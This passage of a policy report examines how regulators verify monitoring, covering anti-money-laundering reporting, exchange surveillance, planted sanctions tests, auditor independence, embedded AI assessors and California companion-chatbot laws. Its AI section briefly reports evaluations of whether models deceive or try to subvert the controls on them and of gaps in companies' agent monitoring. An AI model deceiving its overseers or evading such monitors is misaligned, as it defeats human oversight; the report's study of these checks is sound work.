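Defenders of bank reporting point to its use in investigations. According to FinCEN, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies and estimated that 72% of those conducting investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used bank reports. Along with the tax investigators' figures from the previous section, this is good evidence that some investigators find the reports useful. But an investigator who finds a report on a suspect and later wins a conviction might have won it anyway with a subpoena to the bank. To measure what the reports add, researchers would need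 comparable cases in which investigators had no access to them, and police forces are unlikely to withhold evidence at random for a study.

Comparisons between countries do not help much either, because nearly every country has adopted FATF's standards and those that resisted differ from the rest in many other ways. FinCEN did not try to estimate how much its own proposal would reduce laundering, because it lacked the data.

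### Fake trades on crypto exchanges

Wash trading leaves traces in public data, so researchers can look for it without relying on what an exchange caught. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 cryptocurrency exchanges in 2019. Three held licences from New York's financial regulator, and the researchers classed the other 26 as unregulated.

The first test compared trades with patterns that genuine trading tends to produce. In many kinds of natural data, about 30% of numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9. People also like to trade round amounts, and trades become rarer at a fairly steady rate as they get larger. Trades on the three licensed exchanges fitted these patterns, but trades on many of the unregulated ones did not, presumably because software had generated them.

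Cong and colleagues estimated the amount of fake trading by comparing the ratio of odd to round trade amounts on unregulated exchanges with the ratio on licensed ones. As an invented example, suppose licensed exchanges have $3 of trading in odd amounts for every $1 in round amounts, and an unregulated exchange reports $10 million in round amounts and $90 million in odd ones. At the licensed exchanges' ratio, genuine trading would account for about $30 million of the odd amounts, so the other $60 million, or 60% of the exchange's volume, looks fake. The researchers estimated that wash trading averaged more than 70% of reported volume on the unregulated exchanges.

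The gap is so large that measurement error is unlikely to explain all of it, but it is less clear that surveillance does. The volume estimate uses the licensed exchanges as its benchmark for honest trading, so it cannot measure wash trading on them. One of the three licensed exchanges, Coinbase, paid the CFTC $6.5 million in 2021 to settle charges that included wash trading by a former employee in 2016, before Coinbase had its New York licence.

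Exchanges also chose whether to apply for a licence. An exchange that planned to inflate its volume, which helps it climb the rankings that attract customers, had a strong reason to avoid New York. If those exchanges stayed away, licensing separated honest exchanges from dishonest ones without making any of them more honest. A licence also imposes other duties, including capital requirements and inspections, so the study cannot isolate the effect of having to monitor traders. A better test would follow exchanges before and after they became subject to a surveillance duty and compare them with similar exchanges that did not.

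### Rules and surveillance on stock exchanges

Douglas Cumming and his co-authors have come closer to that design by comparing stock exchanges around the world over time. *Exchange Trading Rules and Stock Market Liquidity* (Cumming, Johan and Li, 2011) scored the rulebooks of 42 exchanges on how specifically they prohibited manipulation, insider trading and abuses by brokers. Differences in the rules were correlated with differences in liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade without moving the price. One would expect less misconduct to improve liquidity, but liquidity is an indirect measure of misconduct.

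A later study, *Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Suspected Insider Trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2015), looked at misconduct itself on 22 exchanges from 2003 to mid-2011. It counted suspected cases of insider trading from unusual trading before company announcements, so exchanges with better surveillance wouldn't appear to have more crime just because they caught more people. Exchanges with more detailed rules and surveillance had fewer suspected cases, but insiders made more money per case.

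Surveillance may discourage people who would have made a small illegal profit, but not those who expect to make enough to accept the risk. If so, the fall in the number of cases exaggerates the reduction in harm. The study also covered only 22 exchanges, which did not tighten their rules at random. Exchanges often invest in surveillance during a wider clean-up, perhaps after a scandal, when prosecutors are also more active and traders more careful.

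In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) accounted for undetected cases by building a statistical model that jointly estimates how often people manipulate closing prices and how often the authorities catch them. They estimated that about 1% of closing prices on American and Canadian exchanges were manipulated and that the authorities prosecuted only a small fraction of cases. Regulators' budgets strongly affected both manipulation and its detection. This is some of the better evidence that policing markets deters manipulation, although it concerns government regulators more than the exchanges' own surveillance, and the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about undetected cases.

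### What the EU's moderation database can show

Since September 2023, the largest platforms in the EU have had to send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict a user's content, including the reason and whether software made the decision. The Commission publishes these records in a database. No bank regulator publishes anything comparable about suspicious activity reports.

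*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million moderation decisions from the first two months of the Digital Services Act's database. Platforms detected and decided on most of the content automatically, and TikTok took more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci) compared 353 million records from the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, with the most at X.

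The database is therefore useful for checking whether moderation systems exist and whether platforms describe them consistently, but not for measuring how much illegal content those systems miss, because it records only the content platforms acted on. If a platform removes 2 million posts one year and 3 million the next, its software may have improved, its users may have behaved worse, or it may have started removing harmless posts. TikTok's higher count is hard to interpret for the same reason, and so is any count of banned accounts that an AI company publishes.

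Researchers can learn more about harm by measuring events outside the platform. In 2017, Germany passed a law that threatened large social networks with fines if they did not promptly remove illegal posts after a complaint. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) compared areas where many people used far-right social media with areas where few did. If the law reduced violence by cleaning up social media, it should have had a larger effect in the areas with heavy use. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell further there, by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use. Posts also became less hateful.

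The effect on violence is small, but few studies of monitoring measure violence at all. The main doubt is whether something else happening in the same areas at the same time caused it. Refugee arrivals and public anger were both falling after 2016, and anger may have fallen fastest where it had been strongest. The law also required platforms to handle complaints, not to search for illegal posts, so the finding is better evidence for a duty to respond than for a duty to detect.

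### What compliance costs

FinCEN estimates that the average US bank or credit union spends about $598,700 a year on its anti-money-laundering programme, the median one $414,300, and all federally supervised institutions together between $3.7 billion and $5.4 billion. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2024), which sells compliance software, put the cost of financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion. That figure also covers Canada and more kinds of work, such as sanctions screening, but a gap this large also suggests that nobody has a firm definition of the cost. Pol's $300 billion estimate comes from extrapolating industry surveys of this sort. Even if the true figure were $30 billion, businesses would still be spending ten times what authorities recover.

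Whether the money is well spent depends on how much crime it prevents, which is unknown. FinCEN cites survey evidence that Americans lost $84 billion in a year to frauds and scams not involving credit cards and got $21 billion back. If fraud were the only crime that banks' programmes affected, they would have to prevent 6% to 9% of the remaining $63 billion in losses to cover the $3.7 billion to $5.4 billion that banks spend on them. The programmes also affect drug trafficking, corruption and terrorism, so the break-even point is lower. It seems quite possible that they reach it, but no study has shown that they do.

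FinCEN expects that under its proposal banks will shift compliance spending from low-risk customers to high-risk ones, and so catch more illicit activity for the same total cost.

### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

A bank can also lower its risk by getting rid of customers, which bankers call de-risking. For example, a shop that sends money abroad for migrant workers might earn the bank $1,000 a year in fees but cost $5,000 in staff time to monitor, because it handles a lot of cash and wires it to poor countries. The bank then has a financial reason to close the account, even if it doesn't suspect the owner of anything.

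It happens on a large scale. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2018 that, over a year, firms had turned away about 1.15 million prospective customers and dropped about 375,000 existing ones for reasons related to financial crime. Some of these customers were criminals, but the figures do not show how many. The same year, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Common reasons were that the bank had filed suspicious activity reports on the account or that the customer had not answered its questions adequately. Since a report requires only suspicion, a lawful customer with an unusual business can easily be reported and lose the account.

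The number of people without a bank account gives only a rough upper limit on the harm. About 5.6 million US households had no account in 2023, according to FinCEN, which could not tell how many lacked one because of money-laundering controls. Many people avoid banks because of fees or because they have too little money to deposit. The figure also omits people who lost one account and opened another, even if they lost a month's wages or a business because of the gap.

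FinCEN expects its proposal to reduce unnecessary account closures, because banks could judge customers individually with less fear of punishment for a minor lapse. That may help where a bank closes accounts to please examiners, but it would not help the money-transfer shop, whose account would still cost the bank more to monitor than it earned. The proposal's instruction to give more attention to higher-risk customers could raise that cost.

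Regulators have tried to make account closures easier for customers to understand. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN and the banking supervisors clarified in September 2026 that a bank may tell a customer that it is closing or restricting an account because of suspected fraud. The bank may also ask where the money came from, as long as it does not reveal whether it has filed a report. An innocent customer who hears the reason has a chance to provide evidence, such as an invoice, before the account closes.

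## Verification: how outsiders test that monitoring works

A regulator rarely sees the misconduct that an operator's monitoring missed, so it needs other evidence that the monitoring works. It can read the operator's documents, require an executive to vouch for the system, review past decisions, test the system with fake misconduct, search the raw data, or station its own staff at the operator's offices. An operator that passes one of these tests may still fail another badly.

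### Documents and signatures

Most supervision starts with documents. An examiner reads the operator's risk assessment, policies, alert rules and internal audits, and interviews the people who run the system. This takes little effort and can expose a bad design, such as a cap on the number of alerts, but it cannot show that the system works as described.

To comply with sanctions, financial firms screen their customers and payments against lists of people and organisations they may not deal with. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used to examine this screening through on-site interviews and reviews of documents and processes, according to Finextra's *The FCA's new sanctions tool*. In July 2022 the FCA told a parliamentary committee that it knew of no material deficiencies in firms' sanctions controls, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA responds to Treasury Committee on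 responsibilities regarding financial sanctions* (2022). By then Starling Bank had spent about five years checking its customers against only a fraction of the UK list. Starling found the fault in January 2023, and the FCA fined it about £29 million in 2024.

New York also requires the board or a senior officer of a bank or money transmitter to sign a certificate every April stating that its transaction monitoring and sanctions screening comply with Part 504, a rule of the state's Department of Financial Services. The rule lists what a compliant system needs, including checks that the data reaching it is complete and accurate. Whoever signs must have reviewed the evidence, but certifies only to the best of their knowledge. In its 2015 draft, the department warned of criminal penalties for a false certificate, but it left that warning out of the final rule.

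A compliance certificate is weak evidence that monitoring works, because it comes from the people responsible for the monitoring. It is more useful as an incentive, because an executive who may have to answer for a false certificate has a reason to ask before signing whether anyone has tested the data feeds. A false certificate also lets the regulator bring an additional charge if the monitoring turns out to be inadequate. In August 2022, New York's Department of Financial Services fined Robinhood Crypto, a cryptocurrency business, $30 million for failings that included certifying compliance when its monitoring was inadequate.

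### Checking old decisions

An outsider can take a sample of alerts that an operator has closed and judge them again, preferably without seeing the first decision. Suppose a bank closed 10,000 alerts last year. An auditor rechecks 100 of them and finds that analysts should have escalated 5. The best estimate is that the bank wrongly closed 500 alerts, but because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 220 to 1,120.

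Re-working alerts is a good test of the reviewers. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) describes a wholesale bank whose analysts were under pressure to meet internal targets. They skipped a mandatory escalation step and let through salary payments for work on ships linked to sanctioned people. An auditor who re-worked those alerts could have caught the error. But this method cannot find misconduct that never raised an alert. TD Bank's analysts could have decided every alert correctly and still missed misconduct in the bank's unmonitored payments.

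A lookback can find such misses, as U.S. Bank's did. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions* reports that Starling reviewed its past payments and found potential sanctions breaches, and that a third party later tested the repaired systems and confirmed that they worked. The number of misses found is a minimum, because the new search also fails to catch some.

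Lookbacks are slow and expensive, and operators usually do them after something has gone wrong, though the FCA recommends doing some before anyone suspects a breach. Lookbacks also require records, so an AI company that deletes its logs after 30 days can review only the last 30 days.

### Planting names in sanctions screening

Real cases are sometimes too rare for a regulator to judge whether monitoring works. According to the FCA, 95% of the firms that repeatedly screened their customers for sanctions had found no true matches since 2022. Such a firm's records would look the same whether it had no sanctioned customers or its screening was broken.

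In June 2022 the FCA began testing firms' sanctions screening with imitation cases. It generated test data on around 100,000 entities, which firms had to run through their own systems. The FCA knew which names belonged to sanctioned people or organisations, so it could compare each firm's alerts with the right answers. A-Team Insight quotes the FCA as writing that the testing tool "transformed our assessment" of name screening.

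The FCA published results in May 2026. When a planted name matched the sanctions list exactly, 90% of the alerts from firms' systems identified the right party. When the name differed slightly, such as by a minor spelling change, 75% did. Both rates improved during the testing programme.

The FCA reports these figures as shares of alerts, so they are closer to precision than recall and don't show how many planted names the firms missed. Suppose a tester plants 200 names and a firm's system raises only 50 alerts, of which 45 are right. Then 90% of the alerts are correct, but the system has caught fewer than a quarter of the names.

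The FCA found several reasons why screening systems missed names. Some systems skipped one-word names and names containing digits by default. Some had a character limit, and longer names failed without raising an alert. Adding a title or honorific to a name on the list could pull its match score below the alert threshold and so hide it. In several cases the firm had to ask its software vendor why the system had missed a name. An examiner reading the firm's screening policy would probably not have found any of this.

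A planted test covers only the part of the system that the test data passes through. The FCA describes a wholesale bank that left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period because a feed between two internal systems had failed. Test names loaded straight into the bank's screening software would still have raised alerts. To test whether all activity reaches the software, as well as whether the software catches what it should, the tester has to plant cases at the point where real activity enters the system, for example by making a payment from an ordinary account.

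Names are also easier to imitate than behaviour. To simulate money laundering, a tester has to decide what launderers do and invent months of plausible transactions. The FCA (2026) has built a synthetic dataset for this purpose too. It lists the choice of laundering patterns among the dataset's limitations and changes in criminals' behaviour among the future risks.

### What 180 catches out of 200 show

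Suppose an auditor plants 200 fake cases of misuse in an AI company's traffic, and the company's monitoring flags 180. Measured recall is 180/200, or 90%. Another 200 cases of the same kinds might give a slightly different result, so the auditor should report a range. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured recall, *n* the number of planted cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 200, it gives about 85% to 93%. With 800 cases and the same recall, the range would narrow to about 88% to 92%.

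Because the auditor already knows that every planted case is misconduct, two hundred cases are enough to get a useful bound, whereas with random sampling reviewers would have to read millions of unflagged conversations. But the confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, and it applies only to the kinds of case the auditor planted, in the proportions the auditor chose.

Suppose 150 of the 200 cases were plain requests and 50 were disguised, for instance as fiction or as a series of innocent-looking questions. The system caught 148 of the plain requests (99% recall) and 32 of the disguised ones (64%). If real offenders disguise half their requests, recall on real misuse would be about 81%, and if they disguise four-fifths, about 71%. Both figures are outside the auditor's interval, even though the auditor's arithmetic was correct. Publishing recall separately for each kind of case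 would help readers, even though the ranges would be wider, at about 50% to 76% for the disguised cases.

None of these numbers measures false alarms. A system that flagged every conversation would catch all 200 planted cases but be useless. The auditor should also plant harmless cases that resemble misuse, such as a novelist's questions about poison, or at least publish how many alerts the system raises on ordinary traffic.

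The operator should not be able to recognise the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI company that knew which accounts belonged to the auditor could review alerts from those accounts faster than alerts from others, perhaps without meaning to cheat.

### Posing as a money launderer

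The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a large covert test of this kind for *Global Shell Games*. They posed as clients to check whether corporate service providers, firms that set up companies for clients, identified their clients as international standards require. The standards require this because criminals use shell companies, which have no real business, to hide who owns money.

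The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries. They posed as 21 fictitious people, as Sharman explained in *Global Shell Games* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014). Some were low-risk clients, such as a consultant from a country with little corruption, while others had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned these approaches at random so that differences in the replies would reflect what the emails said and not the kind of provider that received them.

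Almost half of the providers that replied did not ask for proper identification, and about a fifth did not ask for any photo identification, according to Life & Letters (2014). Providers often did not react to obvious signs of crime. Emails that told them about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the emails mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

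Providers in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which was also unexpected. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which covered 1,639 firms in 176 countries, likewise found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were less compliant. Many inspectors would have looked first at the tax havens, and a regulator judging countries by their statutes could easily have ranked them wrongly.

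The experiment has limits as a measure of compliance. A provider that did not reply might have spotted the risk, or the email might have landed in its spam folder. A provider that offered a company without asking for identification might still have asked before completing the sale. Random assignment largely addresses these problems for comparisons between kinds of email, but not for estimates of how many anonymous companies a criminal could buy.

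The team repeated the experiment in 2020–2021, bringing the total to more than 12,000 requests. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compared the two rounds with a separate dataset of changes in financial secrecy rules between 1990 and 2015. Repeating a planted test can show whether practice changed after the rules did.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020) designed a follow-up on banks that combined a global field experiment with an audit study. It tests whether banks follow the international rules that require them to screen out criminals' money. Banks are harder to test because they must also monitor customers after accepting them. A bank could turn away every suspicious applicant and still fail, as TD did, to monitor its customers' payments.

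### Searching the data and moving in

A regulator with direct access to an operator's data can look for misconduct without relying on the operator's alerts. The CFTC, for instance, collects futures trading data and searches it for manipulation, while the exchanges also conduct their own surveillance.

Two independent searches also let outsiders estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose an exchange's surveillance finds 120 cases of spoofing in a year and the regulator's own search of the same data finds 100, of which 60 are on both lists. The exchange caught 60 of the regulator's 100 cases, so its recall is about 60%. If its 120 cases are 60% of the total, there were about 200 cases, and both searches missed about 40 of them. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

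The estimate assumes that the regulator can find cases the exchange missed as easily as cases it caught. In practice, both will tend to find the clumsy spoofers and miss the careful ones, so the true recall is probably lower than 60%. Data access also requires a regulator with good analysts, and the regulator cannot search data the operator never recorded.

Resident examiners are supervisors who work inside an operator's offices for months or years. They can see how the operator decides matters that affect its monitoring, such as how many analysts to hire or whether to raise a threshold. At TD, a resident examiner could have asked why the bank rejected its own staff's proposal to monitor ACH transfers.

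But an examiner who sees a problem still has to act on it. A US Senate investigation reported in 2012 that OCC examiners had raised more than 80 problems with the money-laundering controls of HSBC's American bank between 2005 and 2010. The OCC did not issue a formal order until late 2010. Examiners who work in the same building as the people they supervise may also come to adopt their views.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
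|---|---|---|
| Document review | Whether the design suits the operator's risks | A system that does not follow its design |
| Officer's certification | Who answers for the system | Faults the officer doesn't know about |
| Re-working closed alerts | Whether reviewers decide well | Misconduct that raised no alert |
| Lookback | A minimum number of past misses | Misconduct the new search also misses, and deleted records |
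| Planted test | Recall for chosen kinds of misconduct | Kinds nobody planted, and gaps before the point where the test cases enter |
| Direct data access | Coverage, and an independent estimate of recall | Activity the operator never recorded |
| Resident examiners | How managers make decisions about monitoring | Problems the examiners overlook or come to accept |

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes

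Even a good test is of little use if the tester has a reason to soften the result. In 2014 PricewaterhouseCoopers agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $25 million over its review of past payments at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, which had hired the firm to search for payments involving countries under sanctions. According to the regulator, the firm's draft report warned that the bank had instructed staff to strip revealing details from payment messages. The bank objected, and the firm removed the warning before the report went to regulators.

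The EU's Digital Services Act also uses private auditors, and requires each of the largest platforms to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the Act bars auditors from charging a fee that depends on the result and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also excludes any auditor that sold the platform other services on the matters under audit in the previous year. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The platform may remove confidential information from the published report, but the European Commission receives the full version.

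Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. The auditors found that the platforms complied with most of their duties but reached negative conclusions on some, including at several of the biggest companies. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful than the overall opinion, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and a platform with one fault therefore gets the same result as a platform with twenty. A platform that receives recommendations has a month to act on them or explain why it has not.

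Critics of the audits worry that platforms help define the standards they are judged by. The Act uses words such as "timely" and "diligent" without giving numbers, so auditors relied partly on the platforms' own definitions and benchmarks. A platform might define timely review of complaints as review within a week and pass, even if its users would have preferred a day. Auditors also declined to reach conclusions on some duties that the Commission was already investigating, often those that mattered most to outsiders.

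Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt anticipated a problem with the market for these audits in *Taming the Few* (2021). Only about two dozen platforms are large enough to need an audit, and some are enormous companies. An auditor that loses such a client cannot easily replace it, which gives the client leverage even if both sides obey the independence rules. The client would have less leverage if a regulator chose the auditor and platforms paid into a common fund.

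The CFTC reviews futures exchanges with its own staff. In a rule enforcement review, the staff choose a period and a set of core principles, interview the exchange's compliance department and read its investigation files. The CFTC then publishes its findings and recommendations. A 2014 review recommended that exchanges owned by CME Group, the largest American futures operator, keep developing ways to identify spoofing. The CFTC's reviewers are more independent than a platform's auditors, because the exchange neither hires them nor decides what they examine. But their tests are not necessarily better. The reviews are occasional and rely mainly on reading files and re-checking old decisions, so they can miss manipulation that the exchange never noticed.

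### Embedded assessors at AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access to their internal work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its results. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for risk assessments. Companies do give it access to models and free use of them.

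OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The terms vary between assessors. Transluce and Apollo have published theirs in some detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception by its models. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-like access.

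According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person Apollo team is spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. Under an unusual condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

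| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |
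| Publication | METR publishes its results and can disclose that Anthropic redacted evidence | Two reports, with limits on the use of staff conversations | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In November, METR published its first results under such terms, an assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

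There is some reason to trust METR's reviews, because METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR has also reported vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

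In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. An accountant with strong social ties to a client's employees might have to decline the audit. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have such ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them.

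Gyges is right about the authority of bank examiners. A bank cannot make them leave, and they can ask the agency they work for to fine it. But METR is more open, since examiners' reports on American banks are confidential by law. Outsiders learn more from a redacted public report than from a confidential one, though the public report does less to make a company fix the problems it describes.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Auditors therefore have no agreed standard to check a company against, and giving them more authority would not solve this. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature, and wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that researchers can develop standards.

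This objection is much weaker for the monitoring of users. The share of planted cases that monitoring catches is a well-understood measure, and an auditor can check coverage against the company's billing records. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they will not show how much customer misuse its monitoring misses.

Assessors have good reasons to start inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some serious risks, which can arise while the company is using the model internally. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs. An outsider with access only to the released product cannot check that coverage.

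NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that some safety researchers consider OpenAI's programme far narrower than the company had promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. By early December, Apollo was also complaining about the scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo negotiated the right to describe such limits in public, but OpenAI still decides how much Apollo sees.

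## What AI deployers must do now

OpenAI and Anthropic admitted outside assessors by choice, but the law also requires AI deployers to do some monitoring. Laws differ in whether a deployer must monitor at all, meet a performance standard, act on what it finds, and submit to outside checks. A US futures exchange must monitor its traders and act on violations, and the CFTC checks that it does, but no rule sets a minimum share of violations it must catch. Most AI laws require less than that. China's rules come closest to requiring all four, though political speech is one of their main targets.

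### California's self-harm protocol

Since January 2026, section 22602 of California's Business and Professions Code has barred companies from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a working protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide and self-harm. SB 243, the 2025 law that created the section, covers AI systems that respond in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that a system can qualify without being designed for companionship, so the definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

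This is a capacity requirement. A company without a protocol must keep its chatbot offline, even if no user has ever mentioned suicide. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so the company has to be able to detect those expressions. It must also publish details of the protocol. The legal mechanism is the same as for an exchange, although the company is looking for users in danger rather than users who misbehave.

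Section 22602 sets no minimum recall. Suppose a company's filter looks only for "suicide" and "kill myself". A teenager who writes about wanting to disappear would get no referral, yet the company could show a written protocol and a filter that works as designed. A court might find such a crude filter inadequate, but it would have no numerical standard to judge the filter by.

The remedy in SB 243 doesn't fit the duty well. A company is in breach as soon as it lacks a protocol. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), people can sue for damages, of at least $1,000 per violation, only if a violation has injured them. Public prosecutors could probably act earlier under the state's general law against unfair business practices.

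From July 2027, companies must also report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and crisis referrals. The office will publish data from these reports. A count of referrals has the same weakness as the EU's moderation database, because it leaves out the users the system missed.

### What SB 1119 adds for children

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The bill is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

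Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. It must also either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that keeps children out must check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but is exempt from most of the other duties.

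The company must also have a documented crisis protocol for child users. If it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless this might put the child in serious danger), connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both.

Earlier drafts were stricter. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July would have required a company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a "substantial risk" that the child might suffer harm. The final law has a higher threshold, no fixed deadline and an alternative to telling the parents. These changes protect teenagers whose parents contribute to the risk, and may make others more willing to confide in a chatbot. But they also allow a company to comply even if no adult who knows the child learns of the danger.

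The stronger response depends on what the company "determines", so a company that looks less carefully has less to do, as under section 2258A. Section 22602 limits this problem by separately requiring a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

SB 1119 partly solves the problem of short record retention. Once a company has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. An investigator could check how the company handled a case it noticed. But if the company never recognised a conversation as dangerous, it can still delete the record on its normal schedule.

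The crisis protocol does not cover threats to other people. A company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt others, but SB 1119 does not require it to warn anyone about a child who is planning an attack. SB 1119 would not have required a call to the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, even if the shooter had been a child in California.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company with 100,000 child users negligently had no crisis protocol, and a court counted all of them as affected, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over failures in the crisis protocol and several other protections.

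### Which version of the audit section applies

SB 1119 contains two versions of section 21814, which requires independent audits, and only one can take effect. The shorter version applies if AB 1405, a separate measure on AI auditors, became law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. The longer version was a fallback in case AB 1405 failed.

AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they set another date, so AB 1405 should take effect on 1 January 2027. That is the last day it can take effect for the shorter version of section 21814 to apply. Some of AB 1405's duties don't start until 2029, but the law can be in effect before then, so the shorter version applies.

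Both versions require a company to have its chatbot audited by 1 January 2029, or before it first makes the chatbot public if that is later, and then every two years. For a chatbot launched after that date, the audit is a condition of entering the market. The company does not have to pass the audit, however, so a critical report would not by itself stop the launch.

A company also needs a new audit before it releases a substantial modification if its own assessment shows that the change would increase the risk to children. AI companies update their models often, and waiting for an auditor could delay a release by weeks, so they have a reason to conclude that the risk has not increased.

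The fallback version would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and banned fees that depend on the result. The version that applies has neither rule and leaves the auditor's conduct to AB 1405. Under that law, an auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count. It also may not evaluate its own work or assign anyone to the audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

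An individual auditor may not seek a job with the company during the audit but may do so afterwards. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months. Auditors must sign their reports, though not under oath, and must list anything in the audit's scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence. That list should help readers judge whether an auditor who reported no problems was able to look for them.

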